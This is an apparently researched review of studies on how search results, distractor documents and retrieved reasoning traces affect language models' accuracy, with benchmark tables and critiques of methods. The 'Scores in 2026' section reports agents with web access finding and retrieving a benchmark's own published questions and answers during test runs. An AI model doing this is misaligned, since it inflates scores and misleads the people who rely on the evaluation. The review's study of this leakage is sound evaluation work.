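The largest difference in any row is six questions, which could be due to chance. In another SealQA experiment, o3-mini and o4-mini each attempted every question five times at medium effort, and a question counted as right if any attempt succeeded. With five attempts, o3-mini got 10 questions right and o4-mini got 18, each about three times as many as in a single attempt. The models were therefore getting different questions right on different runs. For a score like o3's, chance could easily move the total by three questions in either direction, which is enough to produce the rise and fall in the table.

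The scores are consistent with more reasoning effort having no effect, helping slightly or hurting slightly, but they rule out the large, steady gains that longer reasoning brings in mathematics. Pham and colleagues describe a similar lack of reliable gains for GPT-5, although its best score, 43.2%, was at high effort.

SealQA conjectures that long reasoning over noisy results amplifies the noise, because the model spends more steps on misleading material and gets stuck on it. In one example consistent with this, o3 was asked how many times a United States team had won the ICPC World Finals, a programming contest, after 1997. During its reasoning, the model recalled a win by MIT and tentatively reached the correct answer, one, but its final answer was zero.

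But the border question is evidence against the conjecture. GPT-5's reasoning, at high effort, treated the answer as a stable fact that didn't require a search. It briefly raised the possibility that "continuous" might matter, then dismissed it, and the model answered Canada and the United States. More checking would probably have helped. The comparison of Qwen3 versions by Yang and colleagues is also evidence against the conjecture, since thinking made the models more resistant to false search results.

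A proper test would give a model the same retrieved pages at every level of reasoning effort. With built-in search, a model that reasons for longer may also search more, which could change the pages it sees. Only the o3-mini runs used search results pasted in beforehand, and each run produced just two or three right answers, too few to show a trend in either direction.

### Scores in 2026

Pham and colleagues report that the teams behind Gemini, DeepSeek and Kimi have since used the test, and SEAL-0 now appears regularly in reports on new models. Scores have risen a lot since 2025, when the best results in the paper before GPT-5 were 20.7% for Grok 4 and 19.8% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. *MiroThinker-1.7 & H1* (2026), a report on a family of search agents, gives an average of 61.3% over eight runs for the strongest agent in the family and lists Kimi-K2.5 at 57.4%. Pang and colleagues also measured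 61.3% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. These tables leave out the strongest models of late 2026, which may well do better.

Smaller differences mean little, because the same model can have quite different scores in different reports. Bytedance Seed's *Seed2.0 Model Card* (2026) gives GPT-5.2 51.4% and Gemini 3 Pro 45.5%. Pang and colleagues list figures from other reports that reverse the order, with GPT-5.2 at 42.3% and Gemini 3 Pro at 51.5%. The *MiroThinker* report gives GPT-5 51.4%, but Pham and colleagues had measured it at 43.2%. Companies use their own search tools, limits and instructions, and Bytedance Seed takes the higher of a competitor's published score and its own measurement.

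The set-up also affects scores within single studies. In *Seer* (2026), an agent with 397 billion parameters scored 31.5% on SEAL-0 alone and 40.5% with guidance from an added decision model. The agent is probably Qwen3.5-397B, which the *MiroThinker* report lists at 46.9%.

Some of the rise since 2025 could come from leakage. The questions and answers are public on Hugging Face, a site for sharing datasets and models, where an agent with web access can find them. Pham and colleagues acknowledge they could not prevent GPT-5 from finding them. Without search, GPT-5 also correctly answered 11 of 69 questions whose answers had last changed in 2025, after its stated knowledge cutoff of September 2024. Those may be lucky guesses, or its training data may have included later material.

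Pang and colleagues measured leakage on a different test, BrowseComp, by looking for runs in which an agent sought out the test's own questions or answers and retrieved matching text. This happened in 2.1% to 11.2% of runs across five open models, and blocking the sites involved lowered overall accuracy by 0.1 to 5.1 points. Leakage on that scale would not explain GPT-5's 26-point gain on SEAL-HARD, but nobody has measured the rate for SealQA, which is smaller and easier to download. Leakage is less likely to have inflated the scores of 61.3% for the *MiroThinker* agent and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, because both teams blocked Hugging Face during their tests.

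## DeR²: true documents mixed with irrelevant ones

Many search results for SealQA's questions contain a wrong answer, but retrieved text can also do harm when nothing in it is false. ByteDance Seed (the AI research group of the Chinese company ByteDance) and the non-profit research community M-A-P built DeR², a benchmark that can measure this harm. Ying, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe it and report results for 14 models in *Retrieval-Infused Reasoning Sandbox*. The documents, including the irrelevant ones used as distractors, are genuine research papers without planted errors. The models had no web access, so they all worked from the same fixed collection.

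To write the questions, 81 doctoral students at leading Chinese universities chose theoretical papers in their own fields, dated 2023 to 2025. They turned the main result of each paper into a question with one answer, such as a number or a formula. They also listed the concepts (theorems, formulas and definitions) needed to solve it. They then searched the paper's references for relevant papers that contain these concepts and several distractors that do not. Each question came with 6.5 papers on average, none of which stated the answer, so a model had to derive it.

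Each model answered the questions in four settings: with no added material (closed-book), with the list of concepts, with the relevant papers, and with the relevant papers plus the distractors. The table gives scores out of 100 for six of the models and the average for all 14.

| Model | Closed-book | Concepts | Relevant papers | Relevant papers and distractors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 65.8 | 83.8 | 71.4 | 71.1 |
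| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.2 | 80.9 | 68.3 | 53.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 60.5 | 78.3 | 64.8 | 66.0 |
| Qwen3-Max | 53.2 | 70.6 | 61.1 | 41.8 |
| Doubao 1.8 | 52.3 | 74.3 | 64.8 | 52.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 49.3 | 72.4 | 52.0 | 40.0 |
| Average of 14 | 55.9 | 75.4 | 62.9 | 51.2 |

All 14 models beat their closed-book score when they had only the relevant papers. With distractors added, 12 of the 14 scored below their closed-book score. On average, the relevant papers added 7.0 points and the distractors took away 11.7. Five of those 12 were only 0.3 to 3.2 points below, which could be chance, but the other seven were 7.3 to 11.4 points below.

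Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 had similar scores in the first three settings. Adding distractors lowered Gemini 3 Pro's score by 14.6 points and GPT-5.2's by only 0.3, which left GPT-5.2 5.3 points above its closed-book score and Gemini 3 Pro 10.5 below. So a model can score well both from memory and with relevant papers, yet do badly when irrelevant ones are added. Size doesn't explain the difference either, because the score of Gemini 3 Flash, a smaller model than Gemini 3 Pro, did not drop with distractors.

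The paper calls these scores accuracy, but the grading instructions allow partial credit. A grading model marks each answer from 0 to 1 for correctness, completeness and reasoning, and an answer that captures the core idea but has noticeable errors can earn 0.5. The scores therefore don't give an exact harm rate. If they were the percentage of answers that were right, Gemini 3 Pro's harm rate with distractors would be at least 10.5/64.2, or about 16%.

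### Do documents interrupt a workable line of reasoning?

Ying and colleagues attribute the drop below closed-book scores to a failure to switch between two ways of reasoning. A model that receives documents abandons the argument it would have built from memory, even though that argument may have worked, and then fails to build a new one from the evidence. They also report that models often name the right concept but don't apply it. For instance, a model may cite a theorem and then use a familiar rule of thumb instead of working through the theorem step by step.

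In one published example of the second problem, the task is to count the equations in a certain system from algebraic geometry, given three permutations (reorderings of the numbers 1 to 4). DeepSeek-V3.1 had the list of concepts, including the lifted formulation, a method that determines how to build the system. Its response mentioned the method but never built the system. Instead, it used a made-up rule that the number of equations equals the number of places where the three permutations step down, and added 2 + 1 + 1 to get 4 instead of the correct answer, 7.

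The evidence for abandoned reasoning is weaker. Ying and colleagues mainly point to the scores, since several models do better closed-book than with the full set of papers. But that is the result they want to explain, and other causes would produce it too. For example, a model might rely on the wrong paper, or it might stop before reaching one it needed, since the instructions had it list the files and open them one at a time.

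Relevant papers alone raised the score of every model, which is evidence against the idea that documents of any kind are enough to derail a model. The account could still be right if models change their way of reasoning in both settings and the new way works only when the papers are relevant. An average gain can also hide losses on individual questions. Testing this would require comparing each model's reasoning on the same question with and without papers and counting how often it drops an argument that had led to the right answer.

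*Lost in the Noise* (Lee, Jo and colleagues, 2026) supports part of the account. The study gave seven reasoning models an unrelated document along with questions that need no document. All seven scored lower on GPQA, the graduate-level science test that Search-o1 also used, with drops of 2.9 to 26.8 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.4% to 72.0%. All seven also did worse on competition mathematics. Irrelevant text can therefore disrupt reasoning that a model can do unaided, though these scores don't show whether the model abandons a good argument or makes more mistakes within it.

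One of DeR²'s examples fits the account poorly. The task is to find a black hole solution in bumblebee gravity, a modified theory of gravity, with a matter field included. Given the relevant papers and distractors, Gemini 3 Pro built its argument from the evidence, but it took its formula from a paper on the case with no matter field. Its answer, 1 − 2M/r, leaves out a term for electric charge. The error is also partly due to the question, which doesn't specify that the matter field is electromagnetic.

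### Model-written error labels

Ying and colleagues also sampled 50 wrong answers from each of five tested models in each setting and had a model, Doubao-Seed-1.6, diagnose them. It assigned each answer up to two of four causes: a missing concept, a misused concept, a fault in the reasoning, or a numerical or formal error.

The mix of causes was nearly the same closed-book as with the full set of relevant papers and distractors. A missing concept accounted for an average of 39.4 labels closed-book and 40.2 with the full set, and faulty reasoning for 38.8 and 40.2. Misused concepts rose from 2.6 to 7.0 but remained uncommon. That rise is consistent with the claim that models name concepts without carrying them out. None of the four labels describes abandoned reasoning, so they can't be used to test the claim about it.

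The labelling model also counted how many of the needed concepts each answer used. The share was about 28% closed-book, with the relevant papers, and with distractors added, compared with 69% when the model had the list of concepts. If these figures are right, the papers did not lead models to use more of the needed concepts, and the main difficulty is finding a concept in a paper rather than applying it. But the same five models scored 6.5 points higher with the relevant papers than closed-book, so the papers must have helped in some way that the count missed, perhaps because the labels are too crude. The DeR² paper reports no human check of the labels, and the labelling model is from the same family as two of the tested models.

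The fall in scores doesn't depend on these labels, but the proposed explanation does, so that explanation remains a plausible guess. Doubao-Seed-1.6 also graded the answers, which is a weakness in the scores. Its grading errors could create the gap between the last two settings only if they were more severe when distractors were present.

### Shortened papers and screened questions

The full papers were too long for some models, so a program shortened any text over 30,000 characters to its first and last 15,000. In a theoretical paper, the derivations are usually in the middle and the references at the end, so the cut could easily remove the evidence that makes a paper relevant. This happened in the black hole example, where Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning mentions that the derivation was missing.

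If the program shortened each paper separately, as this example suggests, the relevant papers lost the same passages with or without distractors, so the shortening would not explain the 11.7-point drop when distractors were added. But it would make the papers look less useful than they are, and some of the 12 models might have stayed above their closed-book scores with complete papers. If the program instead shortened all the papers as one text, adding distractors could have pushed out relevant material, and part of the drop would be due to missing evidence rather than distraction.

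The instructions also differed, because only those for the settings with papers included rules against guessing and for citing a file to support claims. When given papers, some models might therefore have withheld answers that they would have offered closed-book. This is another reason to trust the comparison between the two settings with papers more than the comparison with closed-book scores.

The students kept a question only if a model such as DeepSeek-R1-0528 or Doubao failed it three times closed-book, without web access. This was meant to ensure that the answer depended on new knowledge, yet the 14 models averaged 55.9 closed-book, and Doubao 1.6 scored 50.6. Partial credit and luck explain some of this. A model with an even chance of answering a question correctly will still fail it three times in a row one time in eight.

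The high closed-book scores undermine the claim that DeR² isolates reasoning over new information, because the models could already answer many of the questions. They also make the test better at detecting harm, since the models had more correct answers to lose. On unscreened questions, models would probably know more of the answers, and distractors could lower their scores more relative to closed-book.

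Another screening rule may have exaggerated the harm. Normally, a model given the concepts also had to solve a question in some attempts but not all. If the model solved it every time, the students could test the model again with the relevant papers and distractors, and keep the question if the model failed at least twice. These questions were therefore chosen because a model did badly in the same setting that later produced the lowest scores. The paper doesn't report how many there were. This makes the size of the distractor effect uncertain, although this rule alone is unlikely to have caused large losses in so many models.

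### A red herring in an economics exam

DeR² has no matched group of non-reasoning models, so it can't show whether reasoning protects a model from irrelevant text. *Wrong and More Confident* (Akimitsu, 2026) compares 38 models on 60 graduate-level microeconomics problems. Each problem has one version with an irrelevant passage, typically 37 words long, and one without. The passage doesn't change the correct answer or the way to reach it. Every model answered each version ten times, five with a request for an explanation and five without.

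The passage lowered accuracy by 12.3 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.6. Every model did worse except Claude Sonnet 4, which improved by 0.2 points. The table groups the models by whether they reason before answering.

| Type of model | Number | Right without passage | Right with passage | Points lost | Share of right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasons by default | 17 | 66.5% | 55.1% | 11.4 | 17% |
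| Can reason, but not by default | 16 | 54.9% | 42.1% | 12.8 | 23% |
| No reasoning mode | 5 | 44.3% | 30.4% | 13.9 | 31% |

Akimitsu concludes that reasoning does not protect models, because the differences in points lost are not statistically significant. But the margin of error is wide enough that models with no reasoning mode could have lost anywhere from about 3 points fewer to about 9 points more than models that reason by default.

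The conclusion also depends on the measure. The last column gives the net loss as a share of the answers that models got right without the passage, and the harm rate is at least this high. By this measure, models that reason by default lost about half as much as those with no reasoning mode. Reasoning may not be the cause, because the groups also differ in size, age and training, and the last group has only five models. Still, equal losses in points are weak evidence that reasoning doesn't help.

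Results from school mathematics also suggest that reasoning helps somewhat. In *†DAGGER*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Kar (2026) added irrelevant facts, such as the number of items owned by someone the question isn't about, to word problems in Bangla. On one of their two problem sets, the reasoning model Qwen3-8B fell from 88.0% to 70.5%, losing 20% of its right answers, and Qwen3-4B lost 24%. Of two standard models of roughly similar size, Gemma 3 12B lost 29% and Gemma 3 4B lost 52%. A third standard model, Qwen2.5-7B, lost only 12%, but it started at just 26.4%. The comparison includes only two small reasoning models, so it can't settle whether reasoning helps.

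When Akimitsu asked for explanations in the economics exam, the share with correct reasoning fell from 57.9% to 45.9% with the passage present, but the share in which the final answer followed from the reasoning hardly changed (85.9% against 84.6%). A reader who checked only whether an explanation was coherent would therefore miss most of this decline. The models also rated the problems as slightly easier with the passage, though this difference could be due to chance.

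Asking the same question several times wouldn't help much either. With the passage present, answers varied slightly more from run to run for models that reason by default, and slightly less for models with no reasoning mode. The shifts were under 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but they suggest that a non-reasoning model is a little more likely to repeat the same wrong answer.

This test differs from DeR² because the passage was part of the problem itself. Exam writers usually include information because a student needs it, so a model has more reason to use every sentence in a problem than to assume that every paper in a folder is useful. Akimitsu shares the problems only on request, to keep them out of training data, so most readers can't judge how likely the passages are to mislead a model or whether any of them makes a problem ambiguous.

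### How many distractors, and how similar?

In *Extraneous Cognitive Load in Large Language Models*, a Stanford University study, Gupta, Liu and Zou (2026) varied the distractors. They hid one problem among others of the same kind and asked five open models, with 4 to 14 billion parameters, to answer only that one. In the arithmetic task, the target might be about Julia's scones. A similar distractor is about Julia's cookies but uses different operations, and a dissimilar one is about a ball player called Gavin. The second task is to trace a chain of invented substances that turn into one another, and the third is to work out a rule, such as adding an exclamation mark to a code, from examples and apply it to a new case.

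The first two columns of results show the effect of adding distractors. The last two compare dissimilar and similar distractors, with the same number of distractors within each task. Each figure is the percentage of correct answers, averaged over the five models.

| Task | No distractors | 19 distractors | Dissimilar | Similar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | 89.3 | 86.8 | 87.8 | 79.7 |
| Following a chain | 93.3 | 90.8 | 93.8 | 97.8 |
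| Finding a rule | 75.5 | 38.3 | 52.3 | 21.0 |

Models coped well with 19 extra arithmetic problems or chains, but 49 lowered accuracy by about 14 points on each task. Similar distractors made arithmetic harder but chains slightly easier. According to Gupta and colleagues, this is because the question about a chain names a substance that appears in only one chain, so the model can find the right one however similar the others are. In their account, a similar arithmetic problem suggests a different calculation for what looks like the same situation.

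The largest drop was in finding a rule, but it is harder to interpret because the printed instructions don't seem to mark which examples belong to the target. If the distractors cover the same subject but follow a different rule, the question may have no clear answer. The arithmetic result is more convincing, though these models wrote only brief explanations, and long reasoning might change it.

In other experiments too, resemblance mattered but didn't reliably predict harm. In *MUDDLE* (2026), which keeps the total length of the documents the same, distractors on the right topic lowered accuracy more than random ones, most clearly for GPT-5 mini. *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models* (2026) compares different kinds of resemblance. Claude Sonnet 4 answered every question correctly when the distractors used names almost identical to the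 right one, but only 88.9% when they shared the format of the right record, the only statistically significant drop in the study.

Lee and colleagues also tested distractors that resembled the question. These usually did more harm than unrelated documents, but on GPQA the unrelated documents did more harm to the three smallest models. A language model wrote the similar distractors, so some may contain false statements, which DeR²'s papers were not designed to include. The study's headline figure, a drop of up to 80%, comes from a harmonic mean, a kind of average that a single very low score can pull down sharply. With an ordinary average over the same 11 tests, the score of the model with the largest drop falls by 45%.

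Even a small proportion of distractors on the right topic may be enough to do most of the damage. Gao, Chen and Huang (2026), in *The First Drop of Ink*, gave models one passage with the answer and filled the rest of a long prompt with other passages. They kept the length fixed and varied the share, p, that was on the right topic but lacked the answer. Their explanation is based on attention, the set of weights that determines how much each part of the input affects the next word. In their model, the weight on the right passage is

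α(p) = 1 / (1 + (1 − p)a + pb + c)

Here a is the total pull of the distractors relative to the right passage if they are all off topic, b is their pull if they are all on topic, and c is the pull of the question and instructions. Because b is larger than a, the weight falls as p rises, most steeply when p is small. In a long prompt, where a and b are large, the weight is roughly proportional to 1/(1 + p(b/a − 1)). Suppose on-topic text has 50 times the pull of off-topic text. The right passage then loses 83% of its original weight when a tenth of the distractors are on topic, and 98% when all of them are.

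Accuracy followed a similar but less extreme pattern. On one set of questions, with prompts of 128,000 tokens, the first tenth of the on-topic distractors caused 58% of Qwen2.5-7B's total loss in accuracy, compared with 10% if the loss had been even. A filter that removes only half of these distractors may therefore do little good. Gao and colleagues found that filtering helped mainly by shortening the prompt, and that removing on-topic distractors made a substantial difference only when almost none remained. Their main results are for models that answer without long reasoning, so GPT-5.2's performance on DeR² doesn't contradict them.

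DeR² shows a gradual decline as the number of distractors rises, but it compares different questions, and those with more distractors may be harder for other reasons. Gupta and colleagues provide a cleaner comparison, using real papers. They asked GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and two Qwen3 models questions about a scientific paper, first with only that paper in the prompt and then with six randomly chosen papers added. The average score, which measures word overlap with the reference answer, fell from 45.7 to 23.7. Some of this drop may occur because a question written about one paper may not make clear which of the seven it refers to.

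## Retrieval from a chosen collection: worked solutions and laboratory safety

If distractors lower a model's score, an obvious remedy is to choose the collection the system searches. Retrieving records of how another model solved similar problems improved answers in competition mathematics, but retrieving text from official safety manuals made answers about laboratory safety worse.

### A filtered general collection

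In *Frustratingly Simple Retrieval Improves Challenging, Reasoning-Intensive Benchmarks*, Lyu, Duan and colleagues (2025) built CompactDS, a collection of 380 billion words from web pages, textbooks, research papers, mathematics sites and question-and-answer forums. They cut the web portion from 894 billion words to 172 billion, largely by keeping only pages that a program rated as educational.

The system uses standard RAG. An encoder converts the question and every 256-word passage into vectors (lists of numbers) that lie close together when the texts have similar meanings. A fast, approximate search finds the passages nearest the question, a stronger encoder reranks them, and the best three or ten go into the prompt.

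Ten retrieved passages raised the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B, a small standard model, from 39.8% to 53.1% on MMLU Pro, a broad exam with ten options per question. Its accuracy also rose from 46.9% to 55.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 29.9% to 32.4% on GPQA. The larger Llama 3.3 70B improved on MMLU Pro and MATH too, but its GPQA accuracy fell by 2.2 points in physics, 5.1 in biology and 5.4 in chemistry. Without retrieval, it had answered about twice as many GPQA questions correctly as the small model, so it had more correct answers that retrieval could turn into wrong ones.

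Lyu and colleagues also tested one reasoning model, QwQ-32B, on the 198 GPQA questions that Search-o1 had used. QwQ answered 115 correctly closed-book and 125 with CompactDS. Search-o1 had gained 11 correct answers, and standard RAG with long web pages had gained only one. But QwQ also reached 125 when they searched Google and gave it only the three most relevant chunks of the pages, so selecting short passages probably mattered at least as much as the collection.

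On MATH-500, CompactDS added 2.2 points, less than the 3.2 points Search-o1 added. The paper counts its 93.2% as a win over Search-o1's 86.4%, but the model already scored 91.0% closed-book in the paper's set-up.

### Retrieving another model's reasoning

Arabzadeh, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue in *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* that ordinary documents supply facts, but hard problems require a method. They instead searched thinking traces, the reasoning a model has written for other problems. Their main collection holds traces by Gemini 2 Thinking, an older Google model, for about 59,000 problems, roughly 90% of them in mathematics.

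They tried the traces whole, cut into 512-token chunks, and in three rewritten versions. One version is a list of at most seven steps, another reduces the solution to its key decisions and central idea, and the third describes likely mistakes and how to avoid them. A small model, Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, rewrote the traces in advance, without access to the test questions, for a total of $65.

One stored problem asks how many coins someone flipped if the chance of at most one tail is 3/16. The trace is 3,867 tokens long, and the list of steps is 391. The steps are to set (1 + n)/2ⁿ equal to 3/16, find n = 5 by trial, and note that the solution is unique because the expression only falls as n grows.

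For a new problem, an encoder finds the three nearest texts in the store. The system puts them before the problem, with an instruction to use any helpful hints and strategies.

The table gives the percentage of correct answers for three reasoning models. AIME means the 60 problems from the 2025 and 2026 competitions. The ordinary sources are six single collections (such as Wikipedia and the mathematics pages of OpenWebMath), CompactDS, and a commercial web search. The table shows the lowest and highest scores among these eight sources.

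| Test | Model | Closed-book | Ordinary sources | Trace chunks | Traces as steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | GPT-5 | 86.7 | 83.3–91.7 | 91.7 | 91.7 |
| AIME | gpt-oss-120b | 78.3 | 63.3–80.0 | 85.0 | 81.7 |
| AIME | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.3 | 41.7–60.0 | 80.0 | 73.3 |
| GPQA | GPT-5 | 83.8 | 82.8–85.9 | 84.8 | 87.4 |
| GPQA | gpt-oss-120b | 70.7 | 34.3–72.2 | 71.7 | 70.7 |
| GPQA | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.3 | 75.8–80.8 | 79.3 | 80.8 |
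| LiveCodeBench | GPT-5 | 57.4 | 56.9–60.9 | 60.9 | 60.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | gpt-oss-120b | 57.9 | 37.6–59.9 | 58.9 | 61.4 |
| LiveCodeBench | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 45.1 | 39.6–47.9 | 48.0 | 47.0 |

Trace chunks beat the closed-book score in all nine rows, which none of the ordinary sources did, but most of the gains are small. GPT-5 solved three more AIME problems with trace chunks, which could be chance, and it did equally well with passages from the code-hosting site GitHub. On GPQA and LiveCodeBench, trace chunks added between 1.0 and 3.5 points, and the best ordinary source usually did as well or better. That comparison favours the ordinary sources, because nobody would know in advance which of the eight would do best.

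Gemini 2.5 Flash on AIME is the exception. It got 48 answers right with trace chunks, up from 32, a repair rate of at least 57%. It got 50 right with the version that keeps only the key decisions.

Some of that gain may come from finishing within the token limit, which Arabzadeh and colleagues set at about 16,000 tokens per answer. The problem in their main worked example calls two sets of integers cousins if they have no members in common and the members of one can be paired with those of the other so that each pair differs by exactly 1. It asks for the smallest set with exactly 4,040 cousins. Without retrieval, all eight of Gemini's attempts reached the limit and stopped mid-sentence. With three retrieved notes on likely mistakes, seven of eight succeeded.

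The solution splits the set into separate blocks of sizes k₁, k₂ and so on, which gives (k₁ + 1)(k₂ + 1)… cousins. Because 4,040 = 2 × 2 × 2 × 5 × 101, the smallest total size is 1 + 1 + 1 + 4 + 100 = 107. The paper prints the notes in shortened form, and that version contains only general warnings about proofs with sets, without the formula or the factorisation. The notes may have helped mainly by keeping the model from taking long detours. The paper doesn't report how many closed-book answers reached the cap, so the size of this effect is unknown.

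The paper describes its AIME scores as averages over eight attempts per problem, but every score corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 60. Averages over eight attempts would rarely do that, so the scores may come from fewer attempts and be less stable than the description suggests.

Rewriting mattered more for small models. On MATH, raw trace chunks lowered the scores of two of four small models, while the step-by-step version raised all four by 6.8 to 13.6 points. Llama 3.1 8B gained 7.6 points with the step-by-step version. Lyu and colleagues had used CompactDS to raise the MATH score of what appears to be the same model by 9.0 points. The two studies used different samples and settings, but their results suggest that ordinary, well-filtered text may help a weak model as much as traces do.

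Retrieving traces can also lower accuracy. GPT-5's score on GPQA fell from 83.8% to 52.0%, a harm rate of at least 38%, when it retrieved traces that gpt-oss-120b had written for the same 59,000 problems. Whole traces, which average 1,641 words, led to lower scores than chunks in eight of nine comparisons and tied in the other.

### Are the test problems in the store?

A store of 59,000 solved problems might include some of the test problems. Arabzadeh and colleagues give two reasons to think it doesn't. The AIME problems were released after other researchers had assembled the source problems, and a filter removed the 1.8% of stored items whose wording overlapped with a test question. GPQA and LiveCodeBench are older, so only the second reason applies to them.

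The filter compares runs of 13 consecutive tokens in the question and the stored item. It removes the item if the number of shared runs, divided by the number of distinct runs in the two combined, exceeds 0.05. A problem with new wording or new numbers would pass. An exact copy inside a long trace might also pass if the filter compared questions with whole traces, as a follow-up check in the paper did. For example, counting words instead of tokens, a 60-word question has 48 runs and an average trace has 1,629, so a trace that quoted the whole question would score about 0.03.

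Still, leaked answers probably don't explain the results, because the largest gains came on the newest problems. Arabzadeh and colleagues also tested a store that held only the final solutions to the same problems, which would have contained any leaked answers too. With this store, Gemini scored 68.3% on AIME, above its closed-book score but below the 80.0% it reached with trace chunks. GPT-5 scored 81.7%, below its closed-book score.

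Part of CompactDS's lead over Google for Llama 3.1 8B could come from a difference in filtering. The CompactDS filter removed a paragraph only if its overlap with a test question exceeded 70%, while for Google results, Lyu and colleagues removed any paragraph that shared 13 consecutive words with the question. Without that stricter filter, Google's scores were 1.4 to 3.6 points higher on three tests.

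Near copies of test questions survived in CompactDS. One GPQA question asks about hydrogen atoms in the second excited state in the atmosphere of Sirius, and the system retrieved a similar question about the first excited state, with its solution. This is a worked example, which helps in much the same way as a thinking trace. But exact copies don't seem to have caused the gains in mathematics, because filtering eight of the single collections raised scores on MATH.

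### Safety manuals that made answers worse

*LabSafety Bench* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in January 2026) tested models on 632 written multiple-choice questions about laboratory safety and on 404 realistic scenarios. In the scenarios, a model has to list the hazards or predict the consequences of an unsafe action.

For retrieval, they used 18 authoritative guidance documents, mostly from the US workplace safety agency OSHA, with others from bodies such as the World Health Organization and the American Chemical Society. Experts appear to have taken the points that the questions test from these same documents. The system found the two most relevant passages, cut each to 500 tokens, and put them before the question.

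Most models did worse with the retrieved passages, on both the multiple-choice questions and the scenarios. Zhou and colleagues name GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 among these, but only R1 is a reasoning model. They also tested the reasoning model o3-mini but don't mention it when discussing retrieval. Mixtral 8x7B improved on the multiple-choice questions, and no model improved on every task. Zhou and colleagues chart the changes and call the decline "notable", but they give no figures in the text, so there is no basis here for estimating a harm rate.

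Zhou and colleagues suggest a cause they call contextual distraction, in which accurate but general passages draw the model away from the details in the question that decide the answer. One question asks for the first step after a large spill of dry ice in a closed room. The right answer is to evacuate, and the wrong options include turning up the ventilation and cleaning up in a mask and gloves. A manual that correctly recommends gloves and good ventilation for dry ice would make both wrong options look better.

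The study didn't test this explanation. It didn't compare the retrieved passages with random ones or count how often the retrieved passages covered the point in question. ChemCrow, a chemistry agent with its own search tools, also lowered multiple-choice scores slightly, which Zhou and colleagues attributed to searches that missed relevant information. Retrieval could have missed relevant information here too.

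A separate experiment is some evidence for their view. They gave models short hints, averaging 139 tokens, with general precautions on the question's topic. GPT-4o wrote each hint from the topic label, so there was no retrieval step that could fail. The hints raised the score of Vicuna-13B, a weak model, by 22.8 points on multiple-choice questions when it reasoned step by step, but did little for the strong commercial models and sometimes lowered their scores. With the hint, Vicuna identified suffocation as a danger in the dry ice question, but still chose to clean up first.

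The lower scores on the scenarios don't necessarily mean more false statements. A judge model scored each answer by the share of expected points it covered, so a model that wrote a shorter or narrower list after reading the passages would lose marks even if every item on it were true.

The commentary *Contextual Distraction* (2026) notes that the tested models were already old when the journal published the study. It proposes that a system answer first, then retrieve, and then reconcile its answer with the retrieved text. A similar order did more good than harm in *Return or Revise?*, but nobody seems to have tried it on laboratory safety.

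### Fit, length and closed-book accuracy

Retrieved text can lower accuracy even when it closely matches the subject of the question. The safety manuals lowered scores, although they matched their questions about as closely as any collection could. In the thinking-trace study, pages from OpenWebMath reduced gpt-oss-120b's correct answers on AIME from 47 to 38, while randomly chosen passages reduced them only to 44. Traces may help more because they show how to get from a problem to an answer, whereas a manual lists precautions without ranking them for a particular accident. This explanation is plausible but incomplete, since it doesn't account for GitHub passages helping GPT-5 on AIME as much as trace chunks did.

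Length can't explain the contrast either, because the safety passages totaled at most 1,000 tokens, fewer than the roughly 1,500 in three trace chunks.

Closed-book accuracy partly explains whether retrieval helps or hurts. GPT-4o scored up to 86.6% on the multiple-choice safety questions and R1 scored 84.5%, so retrieval had few wrong answers to correct and many right ones it could change. But GPT-5 scored 86.7% on AIME without retrieval, and its accuracy did not fall when it was given trace chunks. On the hazard scenarios, most models got worse with retrieval even though none had reached 70% without it.

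The two studies differ in their models, questions and scoring, so comparisons within the thinking-trace study are better evidence that content matters. With the same encoder and instruction, gpt-oss-120b scored from 34.3% to 74.7% on GPQA, depending on the collection it retrieved from. The lowest score, with posts from the forum network Stack Exchange, may partly reflect a technical failure such as unfinished answers, because the other two models lost only one question each with the same source.

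Zhou and colleagues could have run a more direct test. They had an expert-checked explanation of the right answer to every multiple-choice question, and training a small model on half of these questions improved its score on the other half. A collection of those explanations would be the safety equivalent of worked solutions, but the researchers searched only the manuals.

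## Questions with no answer: searching and the failure to abstain

Nearly all the questions in the earlier sections had an answer, even when the search results didn't contain it, as with SealQA's "unhelpful" results. When a question has no answer, a model should abstain or point out what is wrong with the question. Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, tested whether search makes models better or worse at this. They define over-searching as searching that can't improve the response, because the model already knows the answer or because there is none.

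### How OverSearchQA pairs its questions

Their test, OverSearchQA, has 594 unanswerable questions and 594 answerable ones. The unanswerable questions come from older datasets, and the researchers manually removed any that a search might now answer. They then paired each remaining question with an answerable one of similar meaning and length, so that differences in topic or length would not explain the results.

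| Why there is no answer | Unanswerable questions | Example | Answerable counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody knows | 146 | Who won the 2030 World Cup in football? | Where was the last World Cup held? |
| False premise | 192 | How many eggs do tigers lay? | How many cubs does a tiger give birth to? |
| Missing context | 256 | What is the capital of Georgia? | What is the capital of the country of Georgia? |

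GPT-4o-mini judged whether each response to an unanswerable question was an abstention. Asking for clarification or correcting the premise, for example by replying that tigers don't lay eggs, counted as abstaining. A response that didn't count could still be true. "Atlanta" is correct for one reading of the Georgia question, but a model that gave this answer would have guessed which Georgia the user meant.

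### More right answers and more invented ones

Xie and colleagues tested nine models with and without a Wikipedia search tool. On average, search raised accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8% but lowered abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. The paper's headline figures of 24.0% and 12.8% are the same changes in relative terms. The table gives the percentages for two of the models, first without search and then with it.

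| | GPT-4o-mini | o4-mini (reasoning) |
|---|---|---|
| Answerable questions answered correctly | 57.5 → 71.7 | 62.5 → 73.2 |
| Unanswerable questions, model abstained | 53.5 → 47.6 | 52.3 → 49.2 |
| Overall accuracy | 55.5 → 59.7 | 57.4 → 61.2 |
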